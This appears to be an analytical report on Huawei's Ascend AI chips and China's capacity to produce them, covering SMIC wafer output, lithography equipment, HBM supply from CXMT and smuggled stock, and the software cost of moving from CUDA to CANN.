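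Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry after SMIC, can reportedly also make 7-nanometre chips and was expected to process several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Huawei is building factories too, and Patel and colleagues cite reports suggesting that these could together produce more than SMIC by 2026, although nobody has publicly confirmed output on that scale.

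Matching Nvidia would take far more wafers than Huawei's current plans require. Even if SMIC devoted all 60,000 wafers a month to Ascend 950s, with a 35% yield and no packaging losses, it could supply dies for about 18 million chips a year. Those chips would equal about 9 million H100 equivalents, or 40% of Nvidia's estimated output for 2026. SMIC would also have to stop making advanced phone chips.

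### The dies that came from TSMC

Earlier Ascend sales are poor evidence of what SMIC can do, because Huawei had a large stock of Taiwanese dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. These dies could go into either the 910C or the older 910B, which has only one logic die. Epoch AI says that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a shell company, Sophgo.

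The stock was large enough to cover nearly everything Huawei sold at the time. SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, the chips produced over the two years contained about 2 million dies. Even if a fifth of the dies were lost in packaging, Huawei would have needed only about 2.5 million.

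SMIC was making Ascend dies too. Patel and colleagues expected it to produce enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, which was more than Huawei had memory for. If they were right, SMIC already had a substantial production line for large AI dies. But Huawei could have reached its sales figures without those dies, so the sales cannot confirm the estimate.

SemiAnalysis expected the Taiwanese stock to run out by about the middle of 2026. The Ascend 950 is a better test of what SMIC can make, because it cannot use dies made for the 910 series. But TSMC may still be helping Huawei indirectly. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei gets network switches and server processors from TSMC through shell companies, which leaves more of SMIC's capacity free for Ascends.

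### Is N+3 good enough for AI chips?

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) argues that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips, because the limits of DUV and the newness of the process would lead to low yields on dies much larger than a phone chip's. TechInsights thought China might continue anyway out of national pride.

TechInsights soon qualified this in two papers. *China's AI Chip Challenge* (2026), published in April, called the question of whether China could build competitive AI chips "more nuanced" than most policymakers realised. *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), published in May, says that smaller dies and advanced packaging would let Chinese companies reach reasonable yields, large volumes and commercial viability.

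Huawei had already chosen smaller dies for the Ascend 950, which Epoch AI assumes SMIC makes on N+3. By the formula, these dies would have almost three times the yield of 800-square-millimetre ones. So the March verdict may be right about dies near the maximum size and still not apply to the Ascend 950.

Low yield doesn't necessarily make the chips unprofitable. If Huawei paid TSMC $500 million for 2.9 million dies, each cost about $170. Even if a SMIC die cost five times as much, the two dies in an Ascend 950DT would cost about $1,700, less than a tenth of the $20,000 that Epoch assumes for the finished chip. The shortage of wafers is a more serious problem, because a factory that discards two of every three dies needs three times as many wafers as one that discards none to make the same number of chips.

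SemiAnalysis went further than TechInsights and expected SMIC to stop limiting Ascend production by the end of 2025. Its baseline scenario required at most 20,000 wafers a month. At a 35% yield, that many wafers would supply dies for about 6 million Ascend 950s a year, four times the total number of Ascends that Epoch expects in 2026. Even a 13% yield would supply dies for more than 2 million. SemiAnalysis was therefore probably right about 2026, as long as SMIC's capacity is anywhere near what SemiAnalysis estimated.

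That could change as Huawei puts more silicon into each package. If the Ascend 970 had four times as much logic silicon as the 950, it would need eight dies of the same size, and making three million 970s a year would take about 40,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI warns that if Huawei pairs more computing power with each gigabyte of memory, the bottleneck could move from memory to SMIC's wafer output.

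A teardown of an Ascend 950 could settle part of the argument. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reports the spacing of the transistors and of the wires on every level, along with the complete set of masks. The same work on an Ascend 950 would show who made the dies, how large they are and whether the process is really N+3. It would not reveal the yield, because a working chip doesn't show how many others the factory threw away. But if most of a large sample of 950s had units switched off, that would suggest a high defect rate.

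Production volumes would be better evidence of foundry capacity. Epoch's estimate of 750,000 units of the 950PR comes from a report of Huawei's plans, and no one has published a full count of deliveries. If Huawei did deliver that many, SMIC must have produced at least 1.5 million good dies for that version alone. The 950PR also uses a more plentiful kind of memory than the 950DT, so a large shortfall in 950PR production would be stronger evidence of a problem at the foundry.

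### Foreign machines and Chinese replacements

SMIC's output depends on machines it has already bought from ASML. According to Tom's Hardware, these machines make every advanced chip China currently produces. US and Dutch rules keep the newest DUV models out of China, but they have allowed the NXT:1980, even at certain SMIC sites. Patel and colleagues consider that model perfectly capable of 7-nanometre production.

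SMIC has also had time to stock up. When Washington tightens its rules, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies have used these delays to order years' worth of equipment.

A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, is meant to close such gaps. As introduced in April 2026, it would have banned selling immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese chipmakers, and servicing machines already there. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. A machine can keep running for a while without its maker's help, but it needs spare parts and regular adjustment. Chinese factories have been preparing for a ban by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market.

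A weaker version of the bill came close to passing in December. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and the last senator whose approval they needed signed off on 3 December. Under this version, ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines, instead of facing an outright ban. SMIC's losses would therefore depend on how many licences Washington grants. The 150 days could also give Chinese companies another chance to stock up.

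The Dutch government called Washington's attempt to control ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

China's own DUV machines are not ready to replace ASML's. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that Aishengna, a state-owned Shanghai company, had begun producing immersion DUV machines (Potkin, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*). The plan was to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers roughly 130 in a typical year. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were to receive the first ones. The source said the machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's.

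The Chinese machine can reportedly reach 7 nanometres through multipatterning, but no one has published its speed or how accurately it aligns exposures. Analysts at JP Morgan cautioned that making a few machines is different from making machines that work reliably over thousands of wafers. Multipatterning makes reliability harder to achieve because it exposes the same layer several times, and any weakness in alignment affects the layer each time.

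The machine also depends on foreign parts. Tom's Hardware blames delays at Japanese suppliers for the small number of machines planned for 2026. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a September report in the Financial Times that an earlier version contains projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. That version came from Yuliangsheng, a company whose team Aishengna absorbed. If Yuliangsheng got the lenses second-hand, it may struggle to find enough for 20 machines a year.

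Huawei could speed up progress. According to the same report, it invests in lithography equipment suppliers and helps get their machines into factories, including SMIC's. A foundry risks losing expensive wafers when it tries an unproven machine, so it matters that a large customer is willing to push for the trial. Huawei is also testing the Yuliangsheng machine on its own production lines.

Lithography is the weakest part of China's otherwise fast-growing chip-equipment industry. Chinese suppliers provided 35% of the equipment that the country's chip factories bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Their share was above 40% in etching and deposition but only 18% in lithography, most of it for older chips and packaging. Since the end of 2025, factories adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. This guarantees demand for the new machines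 even if they are poor, so regular wafer production at SMIC, with a published yield and speed, would be better evidence of progress than sales.

### China's EUV prototype

An EUV machine would let SMIC print fine layers in fewer exposures and eventually make denser chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. The machine could generate EUV light but had not yet printed a chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

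The mirrors are among the largest obstacles. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine must focus it with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror also absorbs about 30% of the light, so less than 3% would remain after ten reflections. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* says that only Zeiss can currently make mirrors precise enough and that the Chinese team is struggling to copy them. The team also relies on parts salvaged from older machines or bought through middlemen.

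The light source has to be extremely powerful to make up for these losses. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source that it says has 90% Chinese components (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, so with the same mirrors, the Langdao Silex source would take 40 times as long to expose a wafer. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by another method, which is still only a sixth of ASML's output.

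Langdao Silex hopes to sell its source within three to five years. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in South Korea, suspects that the announcements are meant partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Ahn recalls China claiming to have a DUV machine a few years ago, but has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

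Epoch AI expects Chinese EUV machines only after 2030. The official target of 2028 is for working chips, which could mean a few test wafers. A factory would then have to make the process fast and reliable enough for volume production. SMIC will therefore almost certainly have to make the dies for the Ascend 960 and 970 with DUV machines.

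## Whether memory limits the number of Chinese AI chips

SMIC can probably make enough logic dies for the Ascends that Huawei wants to sell in 2026, but getting enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with them is harder. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could produce more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every die that China's advanced factories could make. They expected it to get enough HBM for about 300,000.

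### Why a logic die needs HBM

HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and servers. The manufacturer etches narrow holes through each die and fills them with copper, so that signals and power can travel vertically. It grinds the wafers to a thickness of tens of micrometres, cuts them into dies and stacks eight or twelve dies, joining them with tiny beads of solder. One bad layer can ruin the whole stack, which makes HBM much harder to produce than ordinary memory.

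A logic die can hold only a tiny part of a large model, so it is useless without memory beside it. It also sits idle when data arrives too slowly. In 8-bit arithmetic each parameter takes up one byte, and the chip does about two operations with it per token, a multiplication and an addition. When the chip answers a single user, memory that delivers 4 terabytes a second therefore supplies enough data for about 8 trillion operations a second. The Ascend 950DT can do about 1,000 trillion, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity would go unused.

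An operator could fill that capacity by answering about 125 users in the same pass. But the chip also has to store intermediate results, called the KV cache, for each user's conversation and read them again for every new token. Serving more users takes more memory, so a chip for generating answers needs memory that is large as well as fast.

There are several signs that Huawei is short of HBM. Patel and colleagues point out that when Beijing asked Washington to relax export controls during trade talks in 2025, it asked for HBM, not lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Huawei has also raised the price of its 950DT, quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) a card by September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *HBM smuggling* that in November Huawei was telling some clients to find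 their own HBM.

### One logic design, two kinds of memory

Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). At the beginning of 2026, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produced too little HBM to supply hundreds of thousands of chips, but plenty of LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses LPDDR or something similar. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

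The 950PR has as much memory as the older 910C, 128 gigabytes, but the memory is half as fast, at 1.6 terabytes a second. At that speed, the chip would have to generate answers for more than 300 users at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. The slow memory is a serious weakness for generating answers but not for processing prompts, because a single prompt of a thousand tokens requires enough computation per parameter fetched to keep those units busy.

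Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating answers. An operator can use both versions together, with a 950PR processing the prompt and passing the intermediate results to a 950DT. This split makes sense even without a shortage. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 card has about the same arithmetic and memory speed as the 950PR, and Epoch AI would not be surprised if American laboratories used it in the same way. But American laboratories can buy as many fast-memory chips as their budgets and Nvidia's output allow. A Chinese operator with many 950PRs and few 950DTs could process prompts much faster than it could generate answers.

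### The memory behind 1.5 million chips

Epoch AI built its estimate of Huawei's 2026 production from the memory available for each type of chip:

| Source of memory | Chip | Number of chips | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 0.38 |
| HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 0.34 |
| Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 0.12 |
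| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 0.04 |

Only 16% of the chips contain Chinese HBM. The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but the breakdown is less certain.

Most of the foreign HBM came from Samsung, which had failed to win much business from Western AI chip designers. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks that reached China. It shipped 7 million of them in the month between when the US announced its controls in December 2024 and when they took effect.

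Epoch's estimate of what remained at the start of 2026 takes a few steps:

1. Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. It had already made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Those chips contained 6.1 million stacks.
3. A fifth of the chips failed during packaging, so Huawei had used up 7.6 million stacks and had 2.8 million left.
4. At eight stacks per chip and the same failure rate, 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

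Epoch then adds 150,000 chips because it assumes that HBM smuggled in 2025 let Huawei save some of its stockpile. The result depends heavily on Huawei's share of the stacks. If Huawei had received 70% instead of 80%, the stockpile would have been enough for only 150,000 chips in 2026, not 280,000. Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025.

Huawei cannot use the old memory stacks in its new chips. The old stacks are from an earlier generation and hold 16 gigabytes each, while even the smaller version of the 950DT needs four faster stacks of 24 gigabytes each. The 910Cs therefore provide almost 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026, and Huawei will need a new source of memory to replace them in 2027.

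### What Chinese HBM can support

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM equal about 120,000 H100e, or 0.5% of Nvidia's output in 2026. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support about 1 million H100e a year by 2028. Nvidia would by then be producing nearly 100 million H100e a year, so Huawei would still be producing only about 1% as much.

These shares leave out the 950PR, although its memory can also come from Chinese factories. If Huawei had no foreign memory in 2026, it could still make 990,000 chips totaling 0.5 million H100e, about 2% of Nvidia's output. The 1% figure is a fair estimate of what Chinese HBM supports, but it understates what Huawei could make without foreign memory.

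The forecast depends mainly on how quickly CXMT expands. The estimates come from SemiAnalysis, and they count the wafers that CXMT starts processing into HBM each month:

| End of year | HBM wafers a month | Share of CXMT's HBM that Huawei gets, as assumed by Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 65% |

The extra memory from a twentyfold increase in three years will take time to reach finished chips. Epoch assumes it takes five months to go from starting a memory wafer to finishing an Ascend chip, so chips finished in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT expanded steadily during 2026, it would start about 86,000 wafers by the end of July, or roughly 100,000 including the few from late 2025. By comparison, a factory running at 30,000 wafers a month all year would start 360,000.

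By the same calculation, chips finished in 2028 would use about 725,000 wafers, seven times as many as in 2026. If CXMT reached each stage a year late, however, it would supply only about half as many wafers for those chips.

CXMT has the means to grow quickly. It could already process about 250,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, so 30,000 for HBM would be a small part of its capacity. It had also stockpiled tools, could still buy equipment from Japan for making the vertical connections, and could rely on Chinese packaging companies for some of the stacking. But its ordinary memory lines would need extra equipment before they could make HBM.

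Even very fast growth in Chinese memory production would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia in 2030. Epoch considers a scenario in which Chinese memory makers together process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by then, compared with the 1.4 million some analysts expect, and 30% go to HBM. In that scenario, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

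Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled HBM would be worth more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI calls that quantity implausible.

### From scarce memory to slow chips

The gap in computing power equals the gap in usable memory multiplied by the gap in computing power per gigabyte. In 2026, Nvidia's main chips hold 288 gigabytes each, so 5.9 million of them hold about 1.7 billion gigabytes. Huawei's 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM hold 96 gigabytes each, or 23 million gigabytes in total. Nvidia therefore has about 74 times as much memory.

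Nvidia's chips also have more computing power per gigabyte of memory. Its average chip has 3.9 H100e, or 13.5 H100e per 1,000 gigabytes. The 950DT has about 5.2 H100e per 1,000 gigabytes, so Nvidia's figure is about 2.6 times as high. Epoch's more exact ratios are 73 for memory and 2.7 for computing power per gigabyte, which multiply to a gap of about 200 times in total computing power.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
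|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Arithmetic per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total arithmetic | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Memory speed per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory speed | 71 times | 32 times |

In 2026 memory accounts for most of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. By 2028 Chinese factories would have closed much of the memory gap, but Nvidia's chips would do far more computing with each gigabyte of memory. If China then doubled its HBM output again, Huawei would still be about 50 times behind. More memory would let Huawei make more chips, but more of its disadvantage would then come from how slow each chip is.

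Some of the change in arithmetic per gigabyte comes from Huawei's own choices. The Ascend 960DT will have 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). It will have three times the memory of the smaller 950DT but only twice the arithmetic. With a fixed supply of HBM, switching from that 950DT to the 960DT would cut Huawei's total arithmetic by a third and total memory speed by only a fifth, and each chip could hold a larger model.

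If Huawei kept the smaller 950DT's ratio of arithmetic to memory, Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte in 2028 would be about 6 times instead of 9. The total gap would then be closer to 70 times than 100. But the chips would need more of SMIC's wafers.

Nvidia's plans are uncertain too. Most of its 2028 output should be Rubin Ultra, which early reports said would have a terabyte of memory. The company is now considering as little as 192 gigabytes because HBM is scarce even for Nvidia, the largest buyer. Epoch assumes that Rubin Ultra will have 256 gigabytes and be slightly faster than Rubin. If it had a terabyte and twice Rubin's speed, Nvidia could make far fewer chips from the same memory, and the total gap would be roughly 50 times. With 192 gigabytes and Epoch's assumed speed, the gap would be about 130 times.

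### CXMT's first results

CXMT has begun to make HBM3E, the generation of HBM in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported production in small quantities in August 2026. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 28 October that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months.

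Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's early HBM3E chips meet the specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader, so SK Hynix would get 2.3 to 3.5 times as much usable memory from the same number of chips. In testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, and it will probably cost more than foreign HBM3E.

CXMT's yield could improve quickly, though. If its 25% yield refers to finished stacks of eight dies, each layer succeeds about 84% of the time. SK Hynix's 70% yield would mean about 96% per layer. CXMT would therefore almost triple its output if it raised the success rate of each layer by 12 percentage points. It has already sent customers an updated design meant to improve yields.

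Taller stacks would be much harder to make. At a yield of 84% per layer, only 12% of twelve-layer stacks would work. Huawei lists both 96-gigabyte and 144-gigabyte versions of the 950DT, and Epoch AI infers that the smaller version uses eight-layer stacks because CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce them.

The late start also casts doubt on Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026. With a five-month lag, memory from wafers started in November would not be in Ascend chips until April 2027, so almost all the Chinese HBM in the 2026 chips would have to come from the earlier small-scale production or be of older kinds.

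News about the 950DT is consistent with this. The first computing cluster built with it opened only in mid-November 2026 and cost 1 billion yuan, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At 250,000 yuan per card, that would pay for at most 4,000 chips. A brokerage report summarised in 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) forecast large deliveries at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, limited mainly by production capacity rather than demand.

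If all 240,000 chips slipped into 2027, Huawei's total output for 2026 would fall from 0.88 to 0.76 million H100e. Nvidia's output would then be 30 times Huawei's, up from 26 times. The delay would matter more in 2027, when Huawei has no large stockpile to draw on. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says that CXMT could reach mass production that year.

### Other buyers

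Huawei will have to compete for CXMT's output. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are all increasing production of their own AI chips, and that Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as chips became scarcer. According to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, and Tencent has a long-term deal. Even if these agreements cover only ordinary memory, CXMT will have to make it on wafers that could otherwise be used for HBM.

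Epoch already assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall to 65% by 2028. If that share fell to 50% instead, Huawei would still receive all of XMC's HBM, so its supply of Chinese HBM would be about 20% smaller. Its output would drop from 1% of Nvidia's to 0.8%. China's total output would change less, because the memory would go into other Chinese chips.

### Doing without standard HBM

Huawei can avoid the HBM shortage by using slower memory in more of its chips. In 2025 Patel and colleagues dismissed this option as unsuitable for large-scale inference or for training leading models with modern reinforcement learning. They also predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026. If Epoch is right, Huawei's total for 2026 is well above a million chips, half of them with slower memory.

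Patel and colleagues may still be right about how useful such chips are. The 950PR is useful because it handles the part of inference that needs the least memory speed, so making another million would do little for an operator whose 950DTs were already fully occupied generating answers. Huawei's published plans through 2029 show no sign that it will rely on slower memory more widely.

Software can also reduce the need for HBM. Downing reported that MiniMax's M4 moves its cache to solid-state drives. Nvidia's customers can copy such methods, so these methods help China most where HBM is the main limit on its output.

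Huawei is also designing its own HBM. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company's researchers will describe a stack with a 4,096-bit interface, twice as wide as HBM4's, at a circuits conference in February 2027. A wider interface carries more bits at once, so the stack could match HBM4's speed with each connection running half as fast. That would suit China, whose memory is slower than its rivals'.

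The design joins five layers by bonding whole wafers. This allows very dense connections, but the manufacturer cannot remove bad dies beforehand. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked and the bonding were perfect, only 59% of the stacks would work. Huawei would also need a factory to mass-produce the wafers, so the design does not remove the limit on supply.

### Measuring output by memory speed

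Comparing chips by their arithmetic overstates the shortage for inference. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM provide 1.4% as much memory speed as Nvidia's chips in 2026, almost three times the equivalent figure for arithmetic. Nearly all of the gap in memory speed comes from the amount of memory, since the 950DT has slightly more memory speed per gigabyte than Nvidia's average chip.

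Cunningham's model of inference supports comparing chips by memory speed. Nvidia's GB300 has about twice the memory speed of the 950DT and five times the arithmetic speed. In the model, the GB300 produces 2.9 to 3.3 times as many tokens, which is closer to the difference in memory speed than to the difference in arithmetic speed. The token figure is an estimate, and it covers only inference.

Huawei's position also looks better when the count includes the slower memory in the 950PR and the foreign HBM in its other chips. The 1.5 million Ascends of 2026 would together have 5.6% of Nvidia's total memory speed, about four times as much as the 240,000 with Chinese HBM. Nvidia's lead in total memory speed would then be about 18 times, compared with 26 times in arithmetic.

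## Whether software and developers' habits keep laboratories on Nvidia

A Chinese laboratory that manages to buy Huawei's Ascend chips still has to make its models run well on them. Most of its existing programs are written for CUDA, Nvidia's software layer, which dates from 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. Faults in CANN can keep an Ascend chip far below its theoretical speed. Huawei can fix those faults, but even then a laboratory whose engineers know only CUDA would have to retrain them and rewrite code.

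### From a line of Python to the chip

Most developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework for the programming language Python, and never program the chip directly. One small operation they use is RMS normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model from growing too large or too small. It divides each number x in a list by the root mean square of the whole list:

y = x ÷ √(mean of x² + ε)

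Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On either company's chips, the formula goes through roughly the same steps:

1. PyTorch breaks it into basic operators: square, average, add, take the square root, divide.
2. For each operator, PyTorch looks for a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip. On an Nvidia chip it uses a CUDA kernel. On an Ascend, an adapter passes the request to CANN.
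3. The server's main processor launches the kernels one after another.
4. Each kernel reads its input from the chip's memory, does its calculation and writes the result back.

This gives the right answer but is slow, because it takes five passes through memory. The chip reads the list, writes the squares, reads the squares to average them, reads the list again and writes the result. An engineer can instead write one "fused" kernel that keeps the list in a small, fast store beside the arithmetic units. It reads the list once and writes the result once, so it moves 60% less data.

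For a common operation on Nvidia chips, someone has usually published a fused kernel already. On an Ascend, the developer may have to write it. When people say that Nvidia's hardware and software fit together well, they mean largely that a fast route exists through every layer in this table:

| Layer | What it does | Nvidia | Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Turns a model into a list of operators | PyTorch | PyTorch with an adapter, or Huawei's MindSpore |
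| Operator libraries | Supply ready-made kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN | CANN's libraries |
| Kernel languages | Let engineers write new kernels | CUDA C++, Triton, TileLang | AscendC, Triton, TileLang |
| Communication library | Moves data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |

### Where a port to Ascend loses time

In July 2026 engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute published *SLAI T-Rex*, which describes in detail how they further trained DeepSeek's largest model, V4-Pro, on Ascend 910C chips. Huawei took part in the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The engineers started from an open-source recipe and recorded what the chips did during one training step.

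The recording contains 206,503 kernel launches, not counting communication. About 58% of these kernels finished in under 20 microseconds, but together they took up only 2.2% of the computing time. The chips converted numbers between formats 40,063 times. PyTorch had split some operations, including RMS normalisation, into pieces.

CANN's standard matrix multiplication kept the matrix units more than 90% busy, but the new operations in DeepSeek's model caused more trouble. The slowest kernel was for sparse attention, a method that lets a model look back at only the most relevant parts of a long text. It took 17% of the calculating time, yet the arithmetic units it relied on were busy less than 10% of the time it ran. The rest of that time went mostly to moving data and calculating where it was stored.

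Some kernels were written in Triton, an open-source language that works on several makes of chip. They gave correct results, but the compiler did not make full use of the chip's fast memory, so the engineers rewrote them in AscendC, Huawei's own kernel language. Communication between chips took 52% of the total time. The engineers reduced this by dividing the model among the chips differently and giving the chips other work to do while they waited for data.

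Together the changes made training 2.9 times as fast as with the unmodified open-source recipe on the same chips. This took many separate fixes, since eliminating the slowest kernel would have saved only 17% of the computation time.

Faults that produce wrong answers without an error message are harder to find than slow kernels, and Nvidia's software has them too. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Shan, Quilici and Chen, who write for SemiAnalysis, tried to run it with TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own program for inference (*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, 2026). The code was written for lists of 4,096 numbers, but V4-Pro uses lists of 7,168. A built-in check stopped the program, and Nvidia's engineers removed the check without correcting the length. The program then ran but produced invalid text for more than a week, before Shan, Quilici and Chen repaired it themselves.

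Nvidia benefits because many outsiders use its software heavily enough to find such faults. An engineer on a less popular platform has fewer people to ask, and may not know whether a fault comes from the chip, the compiler, the communication library or the model.

### Why older Ascends were hard to program

A CUDA programmer writes instructions for a single thread, which handles one small piece of data, and the chip runs thousands of threads at once. Each thread can calculate its own memory address. Engineers call this execution style SIMT, for "single instruction, multiple threads".

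The Ascend 910B and 910C use SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which one instruction applies to a whole block of values. The programmer has to choose the size of each block, gather the values into it, and fetch the next block while the chip works on the current one. An AscendC operator also has two parts, a kernel for the chip and a scheduling program for the server's main processor, and the programmer has to keep them consistent.

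SIMD works well for multiplying large matrices, whose values lie next to one another in memory, but sparse attention needs values scattered across memory, in positions that depend on the text. The size of each memory access made this worse. If a program needs 128 bytes from each scattered place, a chip that reads 512 bytes at a time fetches four times as much as it needs.

The Ascend 950 can use both styles. Huawei also cut the size of a memory access from 512 to 128 bytes and gave the chip more capacity for calculations other than matrix multiplication. Sun (2025) says the new design is meant to make programming easier. Shan and his co-authors describe two further aids. Small general-purpose processors on the chip handle work with many branches, which would otherwise go back to the server's main processor. A separate communication engine moves data between chips without interrupting the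 calculating cores.

CUDA programmers will find Huawei's 950 more familiar than its predecessors, but they cannot run their old kernels on it unchanged. They have to coordinate its separate matrix and vector cores, which can each run their own code. The new design also does not make it easier to program the roughly one million 910Cs that Huawei will have made by the end of 2026.

### The failed R2 training run

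The best-known failure on Ascend chips was DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model in 2025. Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Ascends instead of Nvidia chips after it released R1 that January, but training R2 on them ran into persistent technical problems. Three people told the Financial Times that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascends for inference, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025).

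Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, according to two people cited in *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips*. Even with their help, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. Industry insiders also complained that Chinese chips were unstable, exchanged data slowly and had worse software than Nvidia's.

DeepSeek has not explained publicly what went wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*, published soon afterwards, points out that DeepSeek had built all its software around CUDA and may have begun working with CANN only that spring. If so, DeepSeek had a few months to move a training system it had developed over years. It is also not known which Ascend system DeepSeek used, or whether that system had the fast links of the CloudMatrix 384.

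The episode is good evidence that Ascends were not ready for frontier training in mid-2025, but much weaker evidence of why. Unstable hardware, immature software and unfamiliarity could all have contributed. DeepSeek's inexperience with CANN cannot have been the whole problem, because Huawei's engineers knew CANN, though those engineers presumably did not know DeepSeek's code.

The Shenzhen port succeeded a year later on Ascend chips of the same 910 series, which suggests that better software could have solved part of the problem. But training a finished model further is easier than training one from scratch, so DeepSeek might still have failed with the software of 2026.

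### The cost of leaving CUDA

Chinese developers relied almost exclusively on CUDA until recently, according to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026). Even if CANN were perfect, each team would still have to do its own work to switch.

The cost of moving to Ascend affects small companies far more than large ones. If the move took 30 engineers half a year, at $200,000 a year each, it would cost $3 million. That would nearly double the bill for a company buying 100 Ascend 950DTs at the September 2026 price of about $37,000 each. At that price, the 160,000 chips that DeepSeek plans to install would cost almost $6 billion, and the same $3 million would add about 0.05%. Further tuning that made those chips 1% faster would be equivalent to adding 1,600 chips, worth $59 million.

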